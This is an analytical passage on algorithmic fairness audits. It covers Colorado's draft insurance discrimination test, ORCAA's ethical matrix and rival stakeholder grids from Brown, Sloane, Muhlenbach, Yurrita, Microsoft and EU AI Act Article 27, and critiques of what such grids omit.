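The best-documented attempt to turn these ideas into regulation is Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms, SB21-169. The law, which supplied the rows of ORCAA's matrix, also defined the harm. Under *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, in the Colorado Revised Statutes, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses outside data that is correlated with a protected characteristic, people with that characteristic do disproportionately badly as a result, and the harm exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". The legislature left the insurance regulator to write the testing rules after consulting insurers and consumer representatives.

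According to State of Reform, the regulator hired ORCAA to help, so ORCAA's account of the case comes from a participant. Public meetings began in February 2022 and dealt first with life-insurance underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to cover someone and at what price. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023), the regulator published a draft test on 27 September 2023 and took comments for about a month.

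The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, as the draft is called, applied to life insurers that used such data or models built on it. Each insurer would have had to test its approvals as follows:

1. Estimate from names and addresses whether each applicant is Hispanic, black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.
2. Run a logistic regression, the usual form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, with white applicants as the comparison group. The insurer may control for policy type, the size of the death benefit, age, gender and tobacco use.
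3. Stop if the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant, meaning that the p-value is 0.05 or more. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if there were no real one.
4. If the difference is significant, stop if it is less than five percentage points. At five points or more, investigate which variables are responsible.

If p is an applicant's probability of approval, the equation in the second step is:

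log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = c + β₁ × Hispanic + β₂ × black + β₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls

A similar test for prices checked for a significant difference in the premium per $1,000 of cover, then called for further investigation if the premium was at least 5 per cent above the average for all policies.

The five-point limit can be stricter than the four-fifths rule. Approval rates of 75 and 70 per cent give an adverse impact ratio of 0.93, well above 0.8, but a significant gap of five points would have triggered further testing in Colorado. At low approval rates, the four-fifths rule can be stricter. Rates of 10 and 6 per cent give a ratio of 0.6 but a gap of only four points.

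The draft required an insurer to investigate only if it failed both the significance test and the size test, so some gaps would not have been investigated. Suppose a small insurer approves 180 of 200 white applicants and 14 of 18 black applicants. The gap is 12 points, but with so few black applicants the p-value is about 0.12, so the insurer would not have to investigate. Neither would a large insurer that approves 90 per cent of 100,000 white applicants and 89 per cent of 20,000 black applicants. Its gap is highly significant but only one point, even though that means 200 more black applicants are refused than would be at the white approval rate. Regulators could have caught cases like the small insurer's by pooling data from several years or companies. The draft did require each insurer to add new data every year, which would have helped eventually.

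The choice of controls also provisionally settled part of the dispute about credit scores. Tobacco use clearly affects how long someone will live, and an insurer could use it to explain a gap. Credit scores were on the draft's list of external data, so an insurer could not use them as a control in the first test and would have to examine them in the second. The Federal Reserve's mortgage analysis, by contrast, treated the same kind of score as an explanation. Insurers could control for gender even though the law also prohibits sex discrimination, so they would have needed a separate test to check whether they treated women fairly.

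In the second test, the insurer would run two regressions containing all its variables, including medical information, one with race and one without. If adding race lowered the coefficient for credit scores from 0.30 to 0.20, part of the score's apparent effect would have been an effect of race. This is a sensible check, but the draft deemed an external variable unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient differed at all between the two regressions, and the insurer then had to correct the problem. Coefficients almost always shift a little when a correlated variable is added, so nearly every external variable could have failed. Traditional factors, such as medical history, were exempt from this rule however much their coefficients moved.

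### What became of the draft

Colorado has not adopted the test. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade body, proposed its own version, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent the regulator comments on it that September. In January 2025 the regulator was still developing a method with insurance experts and data scientists, according to the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies' hearing slides, *SMART Act Hearing* (2025).

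A separate rule on governance did become binding. Since November 2023, according to Mondaq's *New Final AI Regulation From Colorado Department Of Insurance*, life insurers that use external data have had to maintain a system for detecting racial discrimination and correct any they find. The board or one of its committees must oversee the system. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regulator extended the rule to car and health insurers from October 2025. However, insurers have no official standard for testing for racial discrimination.

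Insurers' annual reports are supposed to describe these tests. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from this requirement for 2024 and 2025, because no testing regulation existed, and expected them to start afterwards. The regulator reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the exemption now also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the regulator adopts testing rules for each type of insurance.

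Five years after the law passed, Colorado has turned a concern about discrimination into a binding duty and a detailed draft test. This is progress from the vague worry in a matrix cell, and ORCAA's framework helped to organise it. But the matrix was only partly responsible, since the legislature had already named the groups and the harm.

It is not known whether insurers now treat customers more fairly. The law makes insurers' filings confidential, although the regulator may publish aggregated data. The law also required the regulator to tell legislators each year how the ban had changed insurance rates, but that requirement was due to expire in July 2025. The slides for the January 2025 hearing contain no such figures, though they estimate that another of the state's insurance programmes will have saved people over $2.1 billion in premiums by the end of 2025.

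Lending has a much longer history of such testing. American lenders have for decades run programmes to test their algorithms for discrimination, yet Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *The Fair Lending Model*, as the first empirical account of how lenders do it.

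## Other stakeholder grids used in audits and impact assessments

ORCAA first asks people what they fear, then works out what to measure. Other designers start with the measurements, a list of values or the theory behind the product. The starting point largely determines which problems their grids can reveal.

### The relevancy matrix

In *The algorithm audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, a physicist and two philosophers with ties to the audit firm BABL AI, propose separating the question of how an algorithm behaves from the question of who has reason to object. They define an audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests, and of the features that cause that impact. They leave out benefits because regulators mainly want to find and limit harm.

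The auditor first defines the purpose of the audit and studies the setting in which people use the algorithm, then lists everyone it could affect and what each has at stake. For essay-grading software, the list would include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor and the education regulator. Brown and colleagues offer no ready-made list of interests because interests depend on the setting. For example, facial recognition threatens privacy more than essay grading does. Like ORCAA, they split a group when its members face different threats.

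The auditor then scores the algorithm on thirteen metrics.

| Category | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias, which the algorithm picks up from society; statistical bias, a systematic gap between its estimates and the truth |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy; stability and repeatability, meaning that trivial changes to the input do not alter the output; economical use of data |
| Transparency | How much people can learn about the algorithm's design; the reasons for each output; the fact that someone is using it; its data use and collection |
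| Direct impacts | How easily someone could abuse it; whether its use breaks anyone's legal rights |
| Security and access | Who can use the algorithm; who can reach its data |

A score can be a written assessment, a number from 1 to 5, or "bad", "indifferent" or "good". Ideally the auditor gives it without considering whether the flaw hurts anyone.

In the relevancy matrix, the auditor judges, for each interest and each metric, how much the interest would suffer if the algorithm did badly on that metric. This judgement should rest on the setting alone, so the auditor can make it before seeing any scores.

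Brown and colleagues illustrate this with two interests of students and two metrics, but they give no scores. The example below keeps their four relevance ratings and adds a third interest, a third metric and invented test results. Suppose a school uses the software for final grades. The software grades essays by students writing in a second language half a grade lower than experienced teachers do, but it matches the teachers on other students' essays, so the auditor scores it poor on societal bias. The vendor tells students clearly what it stores and why, so the auditor scores transparency as good. Moving a comma changes the grade of one essay in ten, which the auditor scores as middling.

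| Interests of second-language students | Societal bias (poor) | Transparency of data use and collection (good) | Stability and repeatability (middling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance | Low relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
| A grade that reflects the essay | High relevance | Low relevance | High relevance |

Each cell holds the metric's score and its relevance, and the auditor looks for poor scores with high relevance. Two cells here meet that description, and the same bias causes both, so one repair would fix them. Transparency is highly relevant to privacy, but the vendor scored well on it, so that cell is not a concern.

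The cell for stability and a proper grade is more problematic. It is not flagged because the auditor rated the result as middling, although a student could drop a grade because of a comma. A stricter auditor would have rated a result of one essay in ten as poor and flagged the cell. Brown and colleagues accept that auditors need standard scoring rubrics and that much of this work remains to be done.

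How the results are used also depends on who reads them. A regulator would look only at the interests it has legal authority over, while a company managing its own risks would need to explain every poor score on a highly relevant metric. A member of the public might reject the algorithm for doing badly on almost any metric relevant to an interest they care about.

Keeping scores and relevance apart saves work. If the school used the same software only for practice essays, the three scores would stand and the auditor would only need to redo the relevance ratings. Stability would probably drop to low relevance, since an erratic practice grade does a student little harm. Separate teams can also work on the two halves, and the auditor is more likely to notice double counting. O'Neil's columns mix people's fears with properties of the system. With the two separated, data quality would become a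 metric, and a defendant's fear of a wrongful high-risk rating would become an interest. Brown (2021), in *The Algorithm Audit*, a blog post about the paper, adds that the separation makes the auditor think about every stakeholder explicitly.

Brown and colleagues concede that the two metrics for direct impacts do not fit this separation, because nobody can judge potential abuse without thinking about the people it would hurt. They keep both because they are useful for catching the most blatant cases. A larger weakness is that the auditor lists the interests and rates their relevance without having to interview anyone. Brown and colleagues describe the instrument as a sketch that needs more development and report no audit that used it.

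### What a hiring tool assumes about people

Some vendors claim that software can judge a job applicant's trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video interview. Such software could give the same answer every time, treat men and women alike and be transparent, all without measuring trustworthiness. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, object on these grounds to audits that concentrate on performance metrics, and they give Brown and colleagues' paper as an example. The criticism is only partly fair, because Brown and colleagues insist on studying the social setting, but none of their thirteen metrics directly addresses whether the quality an algorithm is said to measure is real.

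Sloane and colleagues propose a matrix that describes a hiring tool and includes no stakeholders. Its rows are the tool's name, the stage of hiring, its goal, its data, how it works, what it assumes, and where that assumption came from. They used public information and historical research to fill it in for four commercial products that screen applicants.

| | Hiretual | Codility | Pymetrics | Humantic |
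|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: to assess | Experience | Skill | Ability | Personality |
| Data | Résumés, professional and social media profiles, a proprietary database | Coding tests | Game scores of applicants and workers | Résumés, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
| Assumption | Profiles show who fits a job | Coding tests predict job skills | Game scores predict success at work | Personality predicts job fit |
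| Origin of the assumption | Social network theory | Vocational aptitude testing | Eugenics | Theories of personality types |

The Pymetrics entry refers to the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. The idea has an ugly history, but Sloane and colleagues don't rely on history alone. A vendor could fairly reply that predictions based on the idea may still be correct, and once an auditor has written an assumption down, it may have testable implications.

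Personality tests, for example, assume that personality changes little over time. If so, software should describe an applicant the same way whatever file format she uses for her CV. Sloane and colleagues cite a then unpublished audit by Rhea and colleagues that tested hiring tools for this kind of stability. Failing such a test reveals a serious flaw. If a tool passes, an employer still needs evidence that its scores predict how well people do the job, because software that assigned personalities by the first letter of a surname would also pass.

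The row for the stage of hiring has a more practical use, because employers often chain several tools together and bias from an earlier tool carries over to later ones. Suppose one tool invites 800 men and 200 women to apply, all of them do, and a second tool shortlists 10 per cent of each group, or 80 men and 20 women. The second tool's adverse impact ratio is 1, so an audit of that tool alone would miss the imbalance introduced by the first.

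Developers, hiring managers and job seekers can all use the matrix in principle, but outsiders have to work largely from sales material because filling in the more revealing rows requires interviews with developers and access to the models. Sloane and colleagues present the matrix as a proposal and leave the question of whether it reduces harm to future work.

### Values in the columns

Filling in Muhlenbach's grid for a music recommender is the second step of a three-step design method. The first step is to find a social and economic model that respects people's values. In the third, designers build the values into the software, following value sensitive design, an approach that considers human values throughout the design process.

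The music grid shows two conflicts. The first is that listeners want cheap music, while artists want to make a living from it. 1D Lab, the French company behind the service, handled this in the first step with a business model under which libraries, works councils and other partners pay for their members' subscriptions. The second is between usefulness and diversity, because a recommender that predicts tastes well tends to offer more of the same. Muhlenbach's team measured how far apart pieces of music are and wrote a function that favours a moderate distance. A fan of trip hop would hear dub or acid house, but not classical music. If the listener dislikes the suggestions, the distance shrinks. The software can also favour artists it has recommended less often, which serves equity.

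A second grid, for a recommender of research papers in a French digital library, has one row for researchers as authors and another for researchers as readers, much as Mepham separated farmers from consumers. The grid led the team to value diversity in the recommendations as well as precision. Sports scientists working on a test of motor skills received papers on sign language and other subjects, and judged them relevant.

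Both designs are sensible, but it is hard to tell how much the grid contributed. Muhlenbach does not compare them with the work of a team that had no grid, and 1D Lab's business was already promoting little-known music. He also advises designers to seek a solution that respects every value. A moderate distance can do that for music, but the two sides of the COMPAS dispute wanted kinds of fairness that usually conflict.

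*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges values in a circle, with those expected to clash on opposite sides. Privacy, security and performance lie opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness and the public interest lie opposite values that protect the individual, such as a person's ability to contest a decision. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motive. The design draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and the values come mainly from published guidelines on AI ethics.

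A team works through the framework in five steps:

1. Choose the values that matter for the project.
2. Break each value into criteria. Privacy has six, including consent and the right to have data erased.
3. Choose evidence for each criterion, which can be a number, such as a false positive rate, a practice, such as a complaints procedure, or a document, such as a consent form.
4. Identify the stakeholders who should discuss the conflicts.
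5. Find a way to explain the evidence to each of them.

Yurrita and colleagues describe a hypothetical life insurer that accepts or refuses applicants based on their health, job, insurance history and family medical history. The insurer's developers would see from the circle that explanations can threaten privacy. For instance, telling an applicant that she was refused because of her family's medical history might reveal a relative's illness.

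But the circle does not show every conflict. An insurer that wants to test for racial discrimination needs to know or estimate its customers' race, so fairness conflicts with privacy, and the diagram does not place these two opposite each other. The framework also has no thresholds. Its list of fairness criteria includes several that an algorithm cannot meet at the same time, and the people in the discussion have to choose among them. Stakeholders join at the fourth step, after the developers have picked the values and the evidence.

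### Forms that organisations fill in

Large organisations tend to use simpler grids. Microsoft's (2022) Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules, requires an impact assessment for every AI system early in its development. The public template for the assessment (Microsoft, 2022) lists stakeholders in rows, with one column for potential benefits and another for potential harms. The product team completes a new table for each intended use, so the unit of analysis is the same as ORCAA's use case.

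A guide to the template, also from Microsoft (2022), gives ten prompts for finding stakeholders, from end users to bystanders and people who might misuse the system. It follows an imaginary system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The team gives emergency patients their own row, because the predictions are less accurate for them. One completed row, slightly shortened, looks like this:

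| Stakeholder | Potential benefits | Potential harms |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with scheduled surgery | Knows roughly how long the stay will be and can arrange childcare | Nobody checks a wrong prediction, and the patient's recovery suffers; staff misread a prediction and give the patient too short a stay |

Later pages cover misuse and predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives. The team then lists all the harms together, matches them to goals in the Standard and writes down ideas for reducing them. Reviewers sign the document, and the team updates it at least once a year. The stakeholder table has no severity rating, so minor and disastrous harms look alike until somebody discusses them.

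The guide prompts the team with Microsoft's principles, such as fairness and transparency. Some of these prompts work well. For example, the one on allocating resources leads to the point that poorer patients may have left hospital early because of the cost, so the system could learn to predict short stays for them even when they are very ill.

Prompting a team to consider a harm doesn't ensure that the team will think it through. Another prompt covers systems that perform worse for some demographic groups, and the guide dismisses this harm as irrelevant to the hospital, even though it has already noted that predictions are worse for emergency patients, partly because some have no medical history on file. If recent migrants or people without a regular doctor are more likely to lack a recorded history, the errors will fall disproportionately on them.

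Stakeholder tables are also required only for intended uses. The imaginary team realises that insurers could use the predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays, but it classes this as an unsupported use and reports the risk to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Nobody has to set out how such a refusal would affect different patients. The diabetes score in O'Neil's example, which an employer could use against job applicants, would have the same problem if the vendor intended it only for doctors.

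The public template dates from June 2022. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* web page for other organisations includes an impact assessment template. Microsoft has rewritten the Standard since 2022. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the Standard now has separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, with additional ones for cases such as AI agents. Microsoft's own teams may therefore no longer fill in the template it shares with others.

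The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar exercise a legal requirement. Under Article 27, some organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the categories of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also say who will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to a national supervisory authority.

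The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. Article 27 assigns the assessment to the organisation using the system, which knows its customers or patients better than the vendor but may know less about how the software fails. The organisation does not have to consult the people it names in the assessment.

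Obligations of this kind do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, lists "greater allowances" for these assessments among the changes, so organisations may have less to do than the 2024 text required.

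### Where the concerns come from

The table compares these designs with ORCAA's. Article 27 prescribes a list of contents, not a grid, but an organisation could use a grid to show the affected groups and the risks they face.

| | Rows | Columns | Contents of a cell | Who fills it in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | Stakeholders | Concerns | Severity, as a colour | Auditor, after interviews | Risks to deal with first |
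| Brown and colleagues | Stakeholders' interests | Metrics | Relevance of the metric to the interest | Auditor | Poor scores that matter to someone |
| Sloane and colleagues | Elements of a hiring tool | Tools | Description | Auditor, developer, employer or job seeker | Assumptions to test |
| Muhlenbach | Stakeholders | Values | What the stakeholder wants | Design team, ideally after workshops | Guidelines for the design |
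| Yurrita and colleagues | Values, arranged in a circle | Criteria and evidence | A number, practice or document | Developers, who then consult stakeholders | Conflicts to negotiate |
| Microsoft | Stakeholders | Benefits and harms | Description | Product team | Ideas for reducing harm, and a sign-off |
| Article 27 | Affected groups | Risks of harm | Description | Organisation using the system | Notice to a public authority |

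The most important choice is whether the concerns come from stakeholders, a fixed list or the auditor's metrics, as the essay-grading software illustrates.

Interviews are good at finding harms that people can see or imagine, but they take time. A student might tell an interviewer that she is afraid her teachers will stop reading her work, a serious worry about education that none of the thirteen metrics covers. But she would probably never discover that moving a comma can change her grade, because she submits each essay once.

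A fixed list would add concerns such as whether students can make the vendor delete their essays, and it takes little effort to apply. Microsoft held nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and it would struggle to interview representatives of every affected group for each one. However, whoever writes the list decides which concerns count, and a busy team can mark an item "not applicable" without much thought.

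An auditor using metrics would catch the comma. Metrics also make audits easier to repeat and compare, provided that auditors agree on the scoring. However, auditors who rely on metrics favour what they know how to measure, and they tend to take the system's purpose for granted. An essay grader could agree closely with human graders and still reward long words over good arguments, if the human graders did the same.

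An auditor who already combines interviews with a fixed list could add Brown and colleagues' metrics, since their instrument does not specify where the interests come from. But the auditor would still rate how relevant each metric is to each interest, so the student's worry about her teachers could be listed, rated low against every metric and left out of the results. To prevent this, the auditor would have to show students the ratings as well as the list, and report any interest that no metric covers.

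## Arguments about what the grid leaves out

Critics of the ethical matrix argue that it leaves out some people and some harms entirely, even when an algorithm has a single known use. A more careful auditor could fix some of these omissions by adding a row or asking better questions. Others result from the grid's layout, which has separate rows and one judgement per cell, so filling it in more carefully will not remove them.

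### Who speaks for a row

ORCAA's sketch for Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, shows how easily an auditor can miss a group. The charity had run a helpline for over 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the charity closed the helpline in May 2023, laid off the five paid employees who staffed it and intended Tessa as the replacement. ORCAA's grid lists the saving on staff as a benefit to the charity, but it has no row for these employees or for callers who wanted to talk to a person. Both groups are stakeholders under ORCAA's own definition, so adding two rows would correct the mistake.

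Some groups are harder to add to the grid. In *Ethical Tools*, a chapter on methods for public debate about technology, Cotton (2014) pointed out that animals and future generations cannot join a discussion. Members of the public can, but their interests may be too diverse for one person to represent.

The child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania would raise both problems. *Which Humans?* (2025) says that designers of child-welfare algorithms need to involve caseworkers, foster youth and foster families, and warns that leaving them out can endanger foster youth and drive caseworkers to quit. A foster teenager could describe what a wrong decision did to her, but a two-year-old is too young to do so. The parents under investigation may want the opposite of what the child needs, so one advocate for "families" could hardly represent both parent and child.

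Mepham's example of dairy cows suggests that a row needs evidence more than a spokesperson. Including the cows in his grid for the milk hormone led him to the figures on mastitis. Schroeder and Palmer want every grid to include animals and the environment because neither can represent itself. An auditor of the hotline could fill in a row for young children from records of injuries and foster placements. However, ORCAA takes its columns from interviews, so a group that cannot be interviewed cannot raise a concern that nobody else has thought of.

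Auditors also have to choose among the people who can speak. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) offers four criteria: a stakeholder's power, their legitimacy, the urgency of their claims and the harm they could suffer. Written criteria let outsiders challenge the choice, but these four may favour people who already have influence. In the paper's medical example, doctors and data scientists qualify through their power and expertise. The paper also suggests that officials and politicians may be legitimate proxies for marginalised groups, but in child welfare, officials themselves use the algorithm.

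European law lets organisations decide whether to involve affected groups in fundamental rights impact assessments. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the European Parliament's draft included some stakeholder participation in these assessments. The final Act's preamble says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of the groups affected.

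### Who decides what the audit is about

Even people who are interviewed may have little influence. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) distinguishes consultation, which resembles ordinary user research, from inclusion, in which all stakeholders influence the product, and collaboration, in which they help decide its scope and purpose. ORCAA's interviews are closest to consultation, because ORCAA defines the use case before the interviews begin.

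Developers may have made many important decisions before anyone fills in the matrix. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), a study of public-sector algorithms, found that developers dominate the early stages, including formulating the problem. They make seemingly technical choices, such as how to balance false positives against false negatives, sometimes without involving anyone who knows how each kind of error affects people.

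Geiger, Tandon and colleagues argue in *Making Algorithms Public* (2024) that setting the scope of an audit is a political act, and that auditors should recognise the privilege it gives them. They illustrate this with a coin toss. An auditor can test whether the coin is biased or whether the person tossing it cheats, but neither test shows whether a coin toss is a fair way to decide. They borrow two terms from the French sociologist Bruno Latour to describe the difference. A "matter of fact" is a question that evidence can settle. In a "matter of concern", people also disagree about what the question is and how to investigate it.

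ProPublica and Northpointe argued over the error rates of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, but Geiger and colleagues list objections that measuring error rates could not resolve. An interviewer asked each defendant up to 137 questions, including some about childhood, boredom and how many of their friends had been arrested. ProPublica also objected that the tool's definition of reoffending required an arrest and a charge but no conviction.

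O'Neil's grid for ProPublica's argument had no row for Northpointe or for the police, whose arrests largely determine who counts as a reoffender. The grid shows who suffers from the errors, but not who chose the rows, who paid for the audit or who can overrule it. Her claim that the matrix shows who is in power therefore looks weak in this case.

O'Neil could fairly reply that this grid is poorly filled in. Her method allows rows for the vendor and the police, and its open columns would let a defendant object to the question about friends, which a list of error rates would not. ORCAA therefore starts closer to Geiger and colleagues' approach than most auditors do. The danger comes when the auditor later turns a concern into a number with a limit. A company that stays within the limit has addressed only that concern, but may present the result as if it addressed them all.

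University researchers audited Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with games, and found that it complied with the four-fifths rule. They declined to judge whether the games were a rational or ethical way to assess applicants. Pymetrics then advertised itself as independently audited, although it had helped set the audit's scope and its staff had co-written the resulting paper.

Inviting more people does not necessarily prevent this. *Fairness* (2023) warns that powerful participants may undervalue what vulnerable groups say, and that companies can use consultation to disguise an illegitimate use of power, which is called participation washing. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises research that recommends discussing power relations directly for this reason. An auditor could at least head the grid with the names of the client and whoever chose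 the rows.

Geiger and colleagues' own standard also has a problem. They ask whether an audit helped the public hold institutions to account, and they answer yes for Pymetrics because the controversy led the conference that published the audit to tighten its conflict-of-interest rules. The maker of ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, resisted a full audit, but they answer yes there too, partly because the company's secrecy motivated activists. Almost any audit that caused an argument could pass this test, and a rejected job applicant would still need to know whether the tool discriminated against her.

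Geiger and colleagues' most successful case depended on facts. In Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that the systems were least accurate on darker-skinned women. None of the companies disputed the results, and Buolamwini and Gebru used the attention to campaign on much wider questions. Geiger and colleagues accept that a factual audit can work when everyone agrees on the issues and the standards. For COMPAS, people first needed to argue about the standards, but they also needed ProPublica's figures.

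### Harms that combine

Gender Shades found the highest error rates by combining gender with skin colour. An auditor who wants to check every combination of characteristics soon needs a very large grid, because n yes-or-no characteristics produce 2ⁿ combinations. If an employer's auditor records whether each applicant is a woman, is black, is over 40, has a disability and is a veteran, there are 32 combinations to check.

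| Characteristics | Rows if each is considered separately | Rows if all are combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |

With six concerns as columns, the full grid has 192 cells, too many for a group to discuss in an afternoon. Cotton made the same complaint about adding rows to Mepham's grid, but he also warned that merging groups hides the differences within them.

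Merging groups can hide extreme disparities. Suppose 3,200 people apply, 100 from each of the 32 combinations. The hiring tool passes half of the applicants in 31 groups and rejects everyone in the last, black women over 40 who have a disability and are veterans. Among all women, 750 of 1,600 pass, or 46.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of men. The adverse impact ratio is 0.94, well above the warning level of 0.8. Comparisons on the other four characteristics also give 0.94, so an auditor who tests one characteristic at a time would see nothing wrong.

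O'Neil's rule for splitting rows reduces the problem, because most of the 32 combinations would have no distinct concerns and so would need no row. But someone has to know about a difference before a row can be split, and applicants rarely learn how a tool treats people like them. It would be better to keep the grid short, test the combinations by computer, and add a row for any that does badly.

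That works only for combinations with enough people in them. If one applicant in five had each of five unrelated characteristics, only one in 3,125 would have all five. Auditors can learn little about one person from a statistical test, but they might learn more from an interview.

Auditors sometimes choose not to test combinations of characteristics even when they could. The Pymetrics auditors argued that applying the four-fifths rule to these combinations could force the company to use a less accurate model, and that the relevant American regulators did not recognise them. Geiger and colleagues reply that New York City, San Francisco and Canada explicitly prohibit discrimination based on combinations of characteristics. US federal guidance does not require employers to compare subgroups, but says that the apparent exclusion of one may suggest discrimination. Colorado's matrix, as ORCAA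 describes it, would have separate rows for black people and women but no row for black women.

Concerns can combine, just as stakeholders' characteristics can, and rating each cell separately can miss the combined harm. In her Dataiku post, O'Neil tells auditors to consider each cell individually. Suppose the payments company freezes few accounts but takes a week to hear appeals. An auditor might colour the freezes yellow because they are rare, and the slow appeals yellow because few customers need them. Neither rating would reflect the harm to a customer whose account is frozen and who can't use the money in it for a week while waiting for an appeal.

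Effects can also pass from one stakeholder to another. ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect sounds like gunfire and alerts the police. Cities usually install it only in some areas. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, examined 21 months of police records and found that 86 per cent of responses to ShotSpotter alerts ended with no reported crime. According to a rebuttal that ShotSpotter commissioned, a gun crime could have occurred even if officers filed no report.

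A matrix could have one cell for the police time that false alerts waste and another for residents' encounters with officers. Neither cell would capture the feedback loop that critics of the system fear, in which more alerts bring more police to a neighbourhood, the police record more crime there, and the records justify still more policing. Cotton objects that the matrix relates the technology to each stakeholder separately and has no place to record how the stakeholders affect each other.

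ORCAA's auditors look at the whole grid at the end, but mainly to balance competing concerns, and the matrix has no rule for doing that. Its layout also doesn't show how concerns in different cells affect one another. Auditors could draw arrows between cells or add a separate diagram of causes. Cotton favoured mapping such relationships, though he conceded that a more complex matrix might lose the simplicity that makes it useful.

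### Harms without a row

Some harms do not fall on any particular stakeholder. In the talk that DataIQ reported, O'Neil described social media newsfeeds as a threat to democracy because they spread misinformation that provokes outrage and because they let political campaigns manipulate users with targeted messages. An auditor who asked individual users how a newsfeed could fail them might hear only about wasted time. ORCAA does count how many people a harm affects, so it could give weight to a small harm that millions share, but adding up each voter's irritation would not capture the full damage to an election.

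Mepham's grid partly avoided this problem because it always had a row for wild plants and animals. Schroeder and Palmer proposed adding future generations, who also cannot intervene in decisions that affect them. An auditor could add democracy or the environment to every matrix, and would then have to look for evidence about them.

Groups using the matrix could easily merge the new rows into existing ones. Cotton describes a workshop on genetically modified fish where some participants wanted a row for future generations, but the group agreed to cover them under consumers. The interests of people who want cheap fish now may conflict with those of people who will live with the ecological effects. A row for democracy would also require someone to decide what is good for democracy, and supporters of rival parties may disagree about that.

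Other harms appear only when many organisations use similar systems. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, about one good applicant in ten million is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same tool, and it scores each applicant the same way every time, all ten reject the same one in five. Each employer's matrix would look the same in both cases, however well its auditor filled it in. Detecting the difference requires comparing the employers, which a regulator is better placed to do than an auditor with one client.

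### Whether to build the system at all

Listing an algorithm's faults encourages people to repair them, but repairing facial recognition can itself cause harm. Two years after Gender Shades, Deborah Raji, Gebru and colleagues retested the same systems for *Saving Face* (2020) and found no significant differences in accuracy by gender or skin colour. Critics of police surveillance were still concerned, because police could use the more accurate systems to watch minority neighbourhoods more effectively.

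An older version of this objection, aimed at technology assessment in general, is that assessing a technology after it is developed only legitimises it. Schroeder and Palmer mention this argument from critics but set it aside. *Which Humans?* recommends starting with the problem people face and considering solutions with and without AI. ORCAA starts with an algorithm and its intended use, and mainly asks how the system could fail for someone. That question leaves no obvious place for the answer that nobody should build the system.

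In MIT Sloan Management Review, ORCAA says that if a system's risks are too inconsistent to measure reliably, perhaps nobody should use AI in that setting. But ORCAA leaves that decision to the organisation's leaders and limits the auditor to locating and measuring problems.

There is a good case for this division of labour, because nobody elected the auditor, and an auditor with a veto would relieve the leaders of a responsibility that O'Neil and Gunn want them to bear. But the leaders have usually commissioned the system because they want it. If the auditor reports only faults, and the developers fix them, nobody may ever ask the leaders to justify the project.

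*Saving Face* argues that an audit should begin by questioning the product's use, and that good test results alone cannot justify deployment, though poor ones can be grounds for halting it. This limit would have prevented Pymetrics from treating its successful audit as an endorsement.

Audits that measure a system's faults have led organisations to abandon it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that large, targeted audits were highly effective at this, and that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. So measuring errors need not stop people from asking whether a system should be used at all. But Gender Shades was public, and the companies had not commissioned it. An ethical matrix shared only with the client would put much less pressure on anyone to abandon a system.

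ORCAA could raise the question without deciding it by filling in a second grid for the best alternative, which for Tessa might have been a larger helpline. The charity said its helpline could not handle the growing demand, so the second grid would have had a bad cell for callers who could not get through. It would also have had better cells for the staff and callers in crisis, and the leaders would have had to compare the two grids.

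### Telling a bad grid from a badly filled one

Researchers could test whether the layout causes a fault by giving similar teams the same information but different forms to fill in. To test whether the people cause it, they should keep the form the same and change who fills it in. The tests below apply this method to the five objections.

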